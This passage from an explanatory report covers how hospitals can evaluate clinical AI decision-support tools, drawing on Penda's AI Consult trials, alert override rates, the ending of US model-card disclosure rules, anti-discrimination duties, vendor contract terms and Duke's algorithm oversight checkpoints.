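| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 7.2 points | 13% | 14 |

The tool prevented more treatment errors than diagnostic errors, even though it reduced them by a smaller percentage, because treatment errors were more common to begin with. In a hospital with a diagnostic error rate of 2%, the same 16% reduction in diagnostic errors would prevent only about three per 1,000 visits, compared with 55 at Penda.

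The physicians saw only the records, so fuller notes could have made the care look better than it was. They agreed only modestly on which records contained errors (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it probably doesn't explain the result. The fuller notes are a bigger concern because they affected only one group.

The colours gave some indication of treatment errors. Physicians found these errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a clinician who took a green tick as approval could miss an error. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. The estimate for red is imprecise because few visits ended with a red alert about tests, but Penda would have had reason to ask whether those alerts were worth a pop-up.

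Patients did not clearly do better with the AI tool. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

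The tool also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes of a clinician's time with it and 13.0 without it.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but a hospital would reasonably want a more independent test.

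### The later randomised trial

That test followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

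The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because clinics contributed patients unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

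The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Halving failures would be remarkable for any advice tool, since many things outside the consultation affect whether a patient recovers. The tool may still have a smaller benefit, but detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

Physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, but antibiotic prescribing for fever did not improve. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes in the earlier study may not be typical.

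Some patients may have benefited a great deal. Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. But one such case would barely change the failure rate among thousands of patients. A single hospital's pilot will be much smaller than this trial, so its proposers should promise better decisions, which they can measure, and state that the pilot probably can't show better health.

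### How often clinicians override a red alert

Staff who get too many alerts, especially false ones, may start to dismiss them without reading them, which is called alert fatigue. The Epic Sepsis Model's false alarms made this an obvious risk. The usual warning sign is a high override rate (the share of alerts whose recommendations staff do not follow).

In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review the advice and the clinician's response for 1,000 red alerts. The physicians rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

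The override rate is therefore 23% if partly following the advice counts as following it, and about 81% if it does not. A vendor could quote either figure. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. The other 716 include at most 232 refusals and 195 cases of full compliance, so in at least 289 of them the clinician followed only part of the advice. Partial compliance was thus a more common problem than refusal, and software that counts only dismissed alerts would miss it.

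Overriding can also be the right choice, as it presumably was for some of the 42 alerts with poor advice. A very low override rate might mean that clinicians accept the tool's advice without questioning it. To interpret the rate, a hospital needs someone to review a sample of alerts and judge both the advice and the clinician's response.

These figures do not show how much of the overriding came from fatigue, since clinicians may also have disagreed with the advice or lacked the time to act on it. In the earlier study, most clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved as the weeks passed, but the rate for those who left the most began to rise again towards the end, a change that a clinic-wide average would have hidden. Korom and colleagues suspected that these clinicians had disengaged, which may be a sign of fatigue.

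### What a proposal should state

A hospital can set an alert budget before a pilot, in the same way that it would plan for any other work:

alerts per shift = minutes staff can spare ÷ minutes needed per alert

Suppose a clinician sees 25 patients in a shift and can spare 20 minutes for alerts. At two minutes each, that is enough time for 10 alerts. AI Consult returned 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.6 per visit, so it would run about 190 checks in this clinician's shift. Penda's early figures, read roughly, suggest that 45% of visits produced a red alert. With one alert in each of those visits, the clinician would get about 11, which is over the limit. At the later rate of 35%, there would be about nine. Visits with several red alerts would raise both numbers.

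The budget should also allow for bad advice. If 4.2% of red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, as in the trial, a clinician who gets nine red alerts a shift and works five shifts a week would see about two bad ones a week. It is therefore important that clinicians can dismiss alerts easily.

Penda's experience suggests that a proposal should specify five things. The numbers in the last column are examples for a hospital to replace with its own.

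| What to state | Too vague to test | Specific enough to test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Runs in the background" | Checks the prescription when the clinician leaves the medication field, and responds within three seconds |
| Expected alerts | "Minimal interruption" | At most 10 pop-ups per clinician in a 25-patient shift, based on a silent trial |
| Action expected | "Clinician reviews the advice" | Clinician changes the prescription or keeps it, before the patient leaves the room |
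| Dismissal | "Clinician stays in control" | One click, with an optional reason, and no delay to emergency treatment |
| Stopping rate | "We will monitor use" | Pause if, after four weeks, the share of visits left in red is not at least 10 points below that in a group with hidden alerts |

An optional comment box is useful only if someone reads the comments. A language model could make that task manageable. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used one to summarise the comments users left when they overrode alerts.

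The stopping rate needs a comparison group because a fixed limit is hard to interpret. At Penda, the left-in-red rate was close to 35% when nobody saw the alerts, so a rate of 35% with the tool in use would not show that it was helping. With 400 visits in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points, and somewhat more because visits to the same clinician tend to be alike. A small clinic may need longer than four weeks to reach that many visits.

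Penda's own pilot would have failed this test after the first month, yet its rate of unresolved alerts later fell to half the comparison group's. A pilot that misses the target should therefore first pause for repairs, with a date set for a second test, and end if the tool fails again.

Safety problems need a separate rule with no four-week wait. The hospital should stop the pilot at once if red alerts fail to appear on clinicians' screens, or if a review links the tool's advice to serious harm. In the trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study. A hospital could give the same authority to a named senior clinician who did not propose the tool.

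## US disclosure and discrimination rules: what can a hospital ask of a vendor?

Many of the checks so far depend on facts that only the vendor has, such as how it defined sepsis or which patients' data it used for training. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required some vendors to give hospitals many of these facts in a standard form, often called a model card. That requirement ends on December 28, 2026. After that, hospitals will mostly have to negotiate for this information, but they will still be responsible under federal law if a tool discriminates against their patients.

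### What the card disclosed

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that certifies electronic health record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In ONC's most recent survey, from 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register.

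ONC published the model card requirement in January 2024 in a rule known as HTI-1. It applied to predictive tools, meaning software that learns patterns from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives sepsis alerts and readmission scores as examples. A developer that supplied such a tool with its certified software had to show users 31 "source attributes", which the rule arranged in nine groups. The last column matches each group to the review's four questions.

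| Group | Attributes | What the developer disclosed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it produces and what type of output that is | Need |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision | Need, workflow |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Situations to avoid, and known risks and limits | Workflow |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, how representative and relevant they were, and whether traits such as race or sex were inputs | Data, bias |
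| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | Bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, where, how and on which patients | Data, bias |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's own data and on outside data, plus any studies of patient outcomes | Need, data, bias |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks validity and fairness, and the results on local data | Data, bias |
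| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems | Data, bias |

The card covered data and bias quite well but workflow poorly. A reviewer could learn that a sepsis score was meant to inform ward nurses' judgement, but not how many alerts each nurse would get per shift. The card also did not require particular performance measures, so a developer could report an AUC without the sensitivity or PPV at any threshold.

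The most serious omission was the label, the outcome that the model learned to predict. None of the 31 attributes directly covered how the developer had defined and recorded it. A careful developer describing the output of a care-management score might have explained that it predicted next year's spending. Another could probably have written "risk of needing extra care", which would have given the reviewer no reason to ask about cost.

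HTI-1 also required disclosure but not testing. A developer could mark some items, including external validation, as unavailable, but a reviewer would then at least know that the vendor had no outside results to show. A company that sold a model directly to a hospital, rather than through the maker of certified software, did not have to produce a card at all.

### What ends in December

ONC released HTI-5, the rule that removes the card, on October 26, 2026. The rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC planned to revise the decision support criterion, so software still has to meet some requirements for decision support.

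*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers no longer have to display the source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools under the programme, or regularly review and update both. The risk management duty was separate from the card and arguably more demanding, since it required developers to look for problems and act on them.

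GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. The model card's removal does not seem to be among the exceptions. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* scheduled the decision-support change for the rule's general effective date, and Nonalgorithmic also gives December 28 as the end date for both the card and the risk-management duty.

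Until then, the HTI-1 requirements remain in the regulations. Before December 28, a hospital should therefore save a dated copy of the card for every predictive tool in its record software. It can then compare the copies with the vendor's later claims and see which fields the vendor left empty. HTI-5 doesn't stop vendors from publishing cards, and some may continue because customers want them.

Searching these rules for "AI" alone can miss relevant text, because HHS now often uses "super intelligence (SI)" for ordinary AI. For example, the chart for the proposal refers to "AI-enabled" interoperability, but a similar passage in the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI)-enabled."

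### Was the card worth keeping?

ONC mainly argued that the card did not work. Its proposal said that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for the information, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes these passages in a letter opposing the change. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC also knew of no public evidence that the cards had led hospitals to remove untested algorithms or test a tool on local data.

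Certified developers also complained that competitors outside the programme sold similar tools without having to disclose anything. In the final rule, ONC added that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal discrimination law, according to Nonalgorithmic.

Pennic reports savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, with no end date, and a total of $1.55 billion in today's money at a discount rate of 7%. The total is roughly the annual figure divided by the rate ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = $1.54 billion). It covers every change in HTI-5, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

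Most people who commented on this part of the proposal wanted to keep the card. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not clinicians treating patients. This seems right. A committee might open a card only once, before it approves a tool for thousands of patients, so ONC could learn little about how committees use the card from low use on the wards.

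The critics' evidence has gaps too. California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they had little insight into how the vendor had built its models. But the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became mandatory, so it is better evidence that the problem existed than that the cards solve it. California also cites a survey by the health AI coalition CHAI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But the respondents were CHAI members, and people can value transparency without reading model cards. In 2025, 36 health systems used CHAI's own version of the card, which is somewhat stronger evidence of demand.

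Neither side had much time to collect data, because ONC published its proposal on December 29, 2025, when the requirement had been in force for less than a year. ONC later dropped much of the rest of the proposal, removing 14 criteria instead of the planned 34, but it kept the part about the card.

ONC's weakest argument is that other laws already cover the problem. Many decision-support tools in record software fall outside FDA review, and the discrimination rule applies to the hospital, not to a vendor that only sells it software. Neither reliably gives the hospital the facts it needs. California suggested revising the card instead, which would have answered ONC's complaints better. A shorter version with the label, the threshold and the results for each group might have cost less to produce and been easier to use.

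### What discrimination law requires of the hospital

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly every US hospital does through Medicare and Medicaid. In 2024, HHS added a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from paper scoring charts to neural networks.

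The regulation first bans hospitals from using these tools to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The ban took effect in July 2024 and applies regardless of the tool's inputs.

Since May 1, 2025, a hospital must also make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure any of those traits. For each tool it identifies, the hospital must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. It does not have to stop using the tool. Depending on the problem, it could switch to a different equation, test the results for each group, or train staff on when to disregard the score.

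What counts as reasonable depends on the hospital. HHS said it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A documented pre-pilot review is good evidence of such a process. The model card helped with disclosure because one of its attributes covered the use of race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs. California argues that compliance will be much harder without the card. Hospitals will have to ask each vendor whether its tool uses these traits.

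The duties to identify and mitigate cover only clinical decisions. California's letter describes a tool at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. The tool led to more double-booking of patients from poor and marginalised groups. HHS treats patient scheduling as administrative, so 92.210 probably doesn't cover a tool like this, even though a patient who waits twice as long may well leave without care. The general ban in Section 1557 still applies, and a hospital can include such tools in its review without being required to.

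In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity, but it left 92.210 in place. ONC relied on the discrimination rule when it removed the model card a year later. In November 2026, Nonalgorithmic still described the rule as the federal minimum for tools the FDA does not review.

### Would an inventory of inputs catch a biased label?

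The duty to identify tools would have covered the care-management algorithm that used cost to represent illness. The algorithm did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have listed it for those inputs rather than for its main fault. The table compares it with other tools discussed earlier.

| Tool | Protected traits among the inputs | On the list? | Source of possible bias |
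|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 kidney equation | Race, age and sex | Yes | The race multiplier |
| Care-management algorithm | Age and sex | Yes, but not for race | The label |
| Chest X-ray model that uses only the image | None recorded separately | Probably not | The training images and their labels |
| Language model that reads clinical notes | Whatever the notes mention | Unclear | The model's response to a patient's identity |

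The hospital's next step depends on how it reads the duty to mitigate. The regulation refers to discrimination resulting from the tool's use, not only from the input that put it on the list. On that reading, a hospital with the care-management algorithm would have to consider race as well as age and sex. A hospital that read the duty more narrowly might only check that the algorithm treated older patients and women fairly and record that it did not use race.

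An inventory based on inputs also does little to show which tools to examine first. Age or sex affects the risk of most diseases, so most clinical prediction models use at least one of them, and a hospital might find 55 of its 60 tools on the list. The inventory could even encourage developers to remove those inputs instead of fixing the source of bias. If the developer of the care-management algorithm had removed age and sex, the tool could have dropped off the list while the cost label continued to favour White patients.

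Some hospitals seem to have made a similar mistake with race. In California's inquiry, hospitals that had removed race from their data did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

Language models are the hardest to classify, because a free-text note can reveal a patient's race even though it is not a variable that measures race. California cites a Cedars-Sinai study in which two language models suggested medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder only when the case did not state the patient's race. It is safer to list any tool that reads free text.

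A hospital can fix most of this by adding two columns to its inventory. One gives the label in plain words, such as "total spending next year" or "billing code for sepsis". The other gives the result of comparing equally ill patients from different groups, or the word "untested". Filling in the first might take one email to the vendor. With that column, a reviewer could have noticed that the care-management algorithm was selecting patients by expected cost for a programme meant for sick patients.

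### What changed under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. In 2026, HHS removed liability for disparate impact from these regulations.

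The care-management algorithm is almost a textbook case of disparate impact, since it passed over Black patients without anyone needing to intend it. Under the old regulations, HHS could have investigated a hospital for that effect alone. A Title VI case would now need evidence of intent, which is hard to find when a hospital has simply bought a product that other hospitals also use.

The change matters less for private lawsuits because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact part of Title VI regulations. Enforcement therefore already depended on federal agencies.

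The change's effect on 92.210 is less clear. The Section 1557 regulations refer to the Title VI regulations for some specific prohibitions, so HHS may now read the general ban more narrowly when a tool unintentionally harms a racial group. The duties to identify tools and mitigate their risks have not changed and do not depend on intent. Discrimination based on sex, age or disability comes under other statutes.

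This could discourage hospitals from measuring bias, because a hospital that finds a racial gap and keeps using the tool has created a record that it knew about the gap. A lawyer might therefore advise against looking, even though knowing about a gap is not legally the same as intending it. That would be a mistake for a hospital covered by 92.210, because choosing not to look would be hard to defend as a reasonable effort to mitigate risk.

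State law may still apply. California's attorney general has warned that a hospital could break state law by using predictions from past claims data to decide who gets care, if groups that had poor access in the past lose services as a result. The care-management algorithm closely fits that description. Another example in the same advice is double-booking patients because software predicts that they are the "type of person" to miss an appointment.

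### Which tools the FDA and the EU cover

If a tool is a medical device, the hospital can ask the vendor for its FDA authorisation and the approved description of its use. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software that reads images or issues time-critical alerts is likely to be a device, while software whose reasoning a clinician can check is less likely to be one. The FDA also said that when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, it does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because decision-support software gives a single recommendation.

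The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on hospitals as "deployers" of high-risk AI. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, assign trained people to oversee it, report serious incidents and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data suit the tool's purpose. High-risk AI includes most medical devices that an outside body must assess, and systems for triaging emergency patients. A public hospital that uses a triage system must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

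These duties were to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for separately listed uses such as emergency triage, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A broader duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use took effect in February 2025.

The Act will also require providers of high-risk AI to give deployers instructions covering much of what the US model card contained, including the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. A US hospital could ask any vendor that also sells in Europe for a copy. The vendor will have to write the instructions anyway, so it can't easily object to the cost.

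### What to put in the contract

Nonalgorithmic recommends that the purchase agreement require the vendor to provide the 31 attributes, and to provide them again with every model update. That is a good starting point, but the agreement would have the same omissions as the card. The terms below add what the earlier cases suggest a hospital needs.

| Subject | What the vendor agrees to provide |
|---|---|
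| Documents | All 31 attributes, plus the definition of the label, who or what recorded it, and when each case begins |
| Performance | Sensitivity, specificity and PPV at the threshold the hospital will use, overall and by group, with the number of patients who had the outcome |
| Protected traits | Every input that measures race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and whether the tool reads free text |
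| Local testing | Help with a silent trial, and the right to share the results with other hospitals |
| Changes | Advance notice, a new set of documents, and a period in which the hospital can test the new version |
| Records | An exportable log of each output, with its time and the version that produced it |
| Problems elsewhere | Prompt notice of any serious error or bias found at another customer |
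| Exit | The right to switch the tool off, and to end the contract without penalty if it fails the agreed pass marks |

The contract also has to define what counts as a change, because a vendor may count only a new version number. The hospital needs notice of retraining, a different underlying language model, a revised prompt, a new default threshold or a change in how the software handles missing values. Any of these could make the hospital's own test results out of date.

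The notice period should be long enough for the hospital to test the new version. A hospital with five sepsis cases a day will see about 150 in 30 days. If it measures a sensitivity of 50% on those cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 58%, so the hospital might miss a substantial decline. With 90 days and 450 cases, the margin of error is just under five percentage points. This test works only if the vendor lets the hospital run the new version silently while staff continue to use the old one. Urgent safety fixes need an exception, with the documents to follow within a few days.

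In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company that, according to California's letter, had made false claims about its products to providers. A promise of "95% accuracy" is hard to enforce unless the contract specifies the patients, the outcome, the threshold and who measures it. A promise that a tool is "free of bias" protects the hospital even less, because a vendor can satisfy it by choosing a favourable measure of fairness. The vendor might agree to pay some of the hospital's costs if the tool proves discriminatory, but the hospital can't transfer its duties under 92.210.

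Medicare's experience as a buyer shows why the right to records matters. In its WISeR pilot, AI vendors help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If both figures cover the same requests, clinicians approved 58% of those the AI had not (22 of every 38). The public learned this only because the agency had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them. A hospital can make the same comparison much more easily if its contract gives it access to the vendor's logs.

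Large health systems will find these terms easier to get than a rural hospital with one supplier and no specialist lawyer. A small hospital could use CHAI's model card as a template, join other customers in asking for the same terms, or raise the issue when its contract is up for renewal. It should prioritize the label, the list of protected inputs and notice of changes, which are easy for the vendor to provide and hard for the hospital to find out alone.

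Some vendors will refuse to answer, saying the information is a trade secret. A confidentiality agreement can often resolve this, and the definition of a label is seldom worth much to a competitor. If the vendor still refuses, the committee should record the answer as unknown and judge the proposal on that basis. It might accept the gap for a tool that tidies up clinic letters, but it should send the proposal back if the tool decides which patients get a nurse.

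## Duke Health and other hospitals: how the review is organised and how many do it

A contract can require a vendor to disclose information about a tool, but hospital staff still have to review it and decide whether to use the tool. At Duke Health, the academic health system in North Carolina that built Sepsis Watch, the Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme does this. Duke keeps a registry of its algorithms and evaluates them at checkpoints from development or purchase through to monitoring after launch.

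### Registration and the people who decide

Duke requires any electronic algorithm that may affect patient care to be on the register, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. This covers models that learn from data, rules that clinicians have written from experience or the literature, and tools based on established guidelines. A scoring rule with a badly chosen threshold can harm patients, even though few people would call the last two types AI. The federal discrimination rule also applies to simple tools, so a broad register saves the hospital from keeping two lists.

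Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that the programme had been adding models since January 2021 and was managing 52. No later count seems to be public, and *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review of governance frameworks, still gives 52. The number is probably higher today, since the programme now covers generative tools as well.

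A main committee carries out the review with three subcommittees, which cover regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 people, including doctors, nurses, a biostatistician, a university lawyer and the director of the research ethics board. Eric Poon, Duke's chief health information officer, was chairing the committee in 2026, according to Duke Health.

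Everyone on that list works for Duke, and none is there as a patient. Stanford's ethics reviews, by contrast, use a standing panel of patient volunteers. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for AI heart tests, recommends including patients or the public when the intended use warrants it, as it would seem to for a tool used to decide who gets a nurse.

Duke also develops algorithms that it may sell, so the committee may judge a product in which Duke has a financial interest. Duke asks for any commercialisation agreements on its forms, which at least records the interest. A hospital in the same position could also ask an outside reviewer to read the evidence.

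### One tool through Duke's forms

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases in the life of an algorithm at Duke. During model development, the team tests the algorithm on past records. The second phase is a silent trial, which Duke calls silent evaluation. In the third, effectiveness evaluation, a few users get the tool and Duke compares it with the existing standard. The fourth is general deployment, with regular monitoring.

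Duke also has a fast track with shorter forms. The drafts from May 2024 have separate items for FDA-cleared tools, tools from outside developers and rules based on clinical consensus, so these are probably among the tools that can use it. There are three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Main evidence due |
|---|---|
| Impact Potential | Results on past records, a definition of the true outcome, a workflow diagram, the action expected for each output, and reasons for the local threshold |
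| Real-World Readiness | Results on prospective data, a check of data flow and missing values, a training plan, a fact sheet for users, and a monitoring plan with criteria for updating or retiring the tool |
| Sustained Impact | A monitoring report on performance, clinical impact and adoption, plus a new review of sample charts |

At each one, the team also updates the tool's registration and writes a recommendation, weighing the tool's benefits against the effects of false positives, false negatives and hallucinations (details that a generative model makes up).

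The forms are blank templates, so this example uses a hypothetical tool. A vendor offers a model that predicts which ward patients will develop a pressure injury, a wound caused by lying in one position too long. Nurses would turn flagged patients more often. The wards treat 1,000 patients a month, and 40 of them develop a pressure injury.

Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024) calls for the "baseline truth" against which the team will compare the output, and for a check of the tool on "a small, representative cohort". A random sample of 50 charts would contain only about two injuries, too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, so the team instead reads 30 charts with a recorded injury and 30 without. In five of the 30 charts with an injury, the patient already had the wound on arrival. Turning the patient on the ward could not have prevented those injuries, so the team changes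 the definition before it tests the model.

If the 40 injuries a month are those that remain under the new definition, and the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85% on past records, it would raise 28 true flags and 144 false ones a month. That is nearly six flags a day, with a PPV of 16%. The form also includes measures of impact such as net benefit. At a threshold probability of 10%, the model's net benefit is 12 per 1,000 patients, compared with −67 for turning everyone more often. These results seem good enough for a silent trial.

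Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) then requires prospective data. In two months of running silently, the model catches 48 of 80 injuries, a sensitivity of 60%. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the true figure might still be 70%. The item on missing values is more informative. One input, a skin score that nurses often enter at the end of the shift, is missing from 3% of the old records but from 30% of the live ones when the model runs. The committee could ask the team to run the model later in the day and repeat the test.

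Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) covers clinical impact and adoption as well as performance after launch, and the example shows why all three are needed. If extra turning prevents half of the injuries among the patients the model correctly flags, 14 of those 28 patients stay well and now count as false alarms. The 12 injuries that the model misses still occur. Measured sensitivity falls from 70% to 54% (14 of 26), and the PPV falls from 16% to 8%. A team that had promised to retire the tool if its PPV dropped below 10% would have to retire it because it had prevented injuries. Total injuries, which fall from 40 to 26, are a better measure, preferably compared with those on wards that don't have the tool yet.

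The fast-track forms require fairness results but don't specify the groups or the number of patients with the outcome, so a team could satisfy them with a comparison too small to detect a difference. It is also unclear whether fast-track tools go through the small-scale comparison with existing care, because none of the three forms requires one before general use. The full track may be stricter, and Duke may have changed the requirements since it drafted these forms in 2024.

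Duke has a longer guide to the evidence it expects. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* describes how the programme turned five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, into specific criteria so that verdicts would depend less on who was reviewing.

### How other committees differ

Duke collects evidence under all five principles at every checkpoint and asks for stronger evidence as the tool gets closer to patients. At UC Davis, a proposal must pass a first set of questions, about purpose and feasibility (S.M.A.R.T.), before it reaches the second, about safety and accuracy (S.A.F.E.). This spares the data scientists from testing a model that nobody would use. However, a badly explained proposal can fail before anyone learns how good the model is, so the committee should let people resubmit.

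Mount Sinai, in New York, does not let vendors attend its review meetings. Reviewers can then discuss a product's faults freely, and the vendor can't steer the discussion or learn what the hospital thinks of a competitor. The drawback is that reviewers and vendors have to handle technical questions in writing, although written answers are easier to hold a vendor to later. A ban on vendors doesn't cover in-house developers, who may work near the people reviewing their model, but they could leave the meeting before the vote.

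Michigan Medicine's committee has a written charter. A charter is a good place to set out who can approve a tool, who can switch it off and what happens when a department ignores the committee. Michigan had to decide whether to switch off a tool in April 2020, when it paused its sepsis alerts. A hospital without a named decision-maker would have had to work out who could make that decision during the first weeks of a pandemic.

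Committees also report their results differently. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications in a large health system. It uses "retirement" for tools the system no longer needed, not for tools withdrawn because of errors. Refusal rates are hard to compare, so a single refusal doesn't necessarily make this committee more lenient than Stanford's, where four of the first six proposals went no further. Staff who know the standard may drop weak ideas before submitting them, and the committee would then rightly refuse few proposals.

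### Sorting proposals by risk

Most committees would soon have a backlog if they fully assessed every proposal. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which Duke co-founded, publishes a Risk Categorization Tool to deal with this. Version 3, from September 2026, sorts use cases into three levels of risk and leaves the detailed assessment for later. Low risk at this stage means only that a failure would probably do little harm, and isn't evidence that the proposed AI works.

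An invented hospital with 60 proposals a year shows how much time the sorting can save:

| Level | Example | Proposals a year | Review hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Correcting the grammar of clinic letters | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Medium | Reordering a radiologist's reading list | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| High | Selecting patients for urgent treatment | 5 | 120 | 600 |
| All | | 60 | | 980 |

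At 1,800 working hours a year, this takes just over half of one person's time. Giving all 60 the longest review would take 7,200 hours, or four people working full time.

The sorting then becomes the most important decision, because a dangerous tool placed at the low level gets only two hours of review. The grammar tool, for example, might change "no known allergies" to "known allergies". If four of the 40 low-level tools really belonged higher up, a full review of two chosen at random would include at least one of them only about 19% of the time. Such spot checks are worth doing but can't be the main safeguard. It would help more if someone other than the proposer assigned the level, and if the hospital reassigned it whenever the use changed. The X-ray software, for instance, carries more risk when it reads alone at night than when it reorders a list by day.

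### How many hospitals test their tools

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias, or about 40% and 29% of all hospitals. Among hospitals with models, 79% got them from the company that supplied their record software.

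Newer figures are higher. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that about 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, a little over 80% reported evaluating models for accuracy and around three-quarters for bias. Some of the increase is probably real, as more hospitals have set up committees, but some may come from how analysts count a hospital that tests only a few of its models.

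Neither survey quite measures pre-pilot review. A hospital can truthfully answer yes if it tests a model a year after launch. It can also count a vendor's slide of local results as an evaluation, or a comparison of men and women as a test for bias. The share of hospitals that put most tools through checkpoints like Duke's before the tools affect patients is therefore unknown, but it must be well below 80%.

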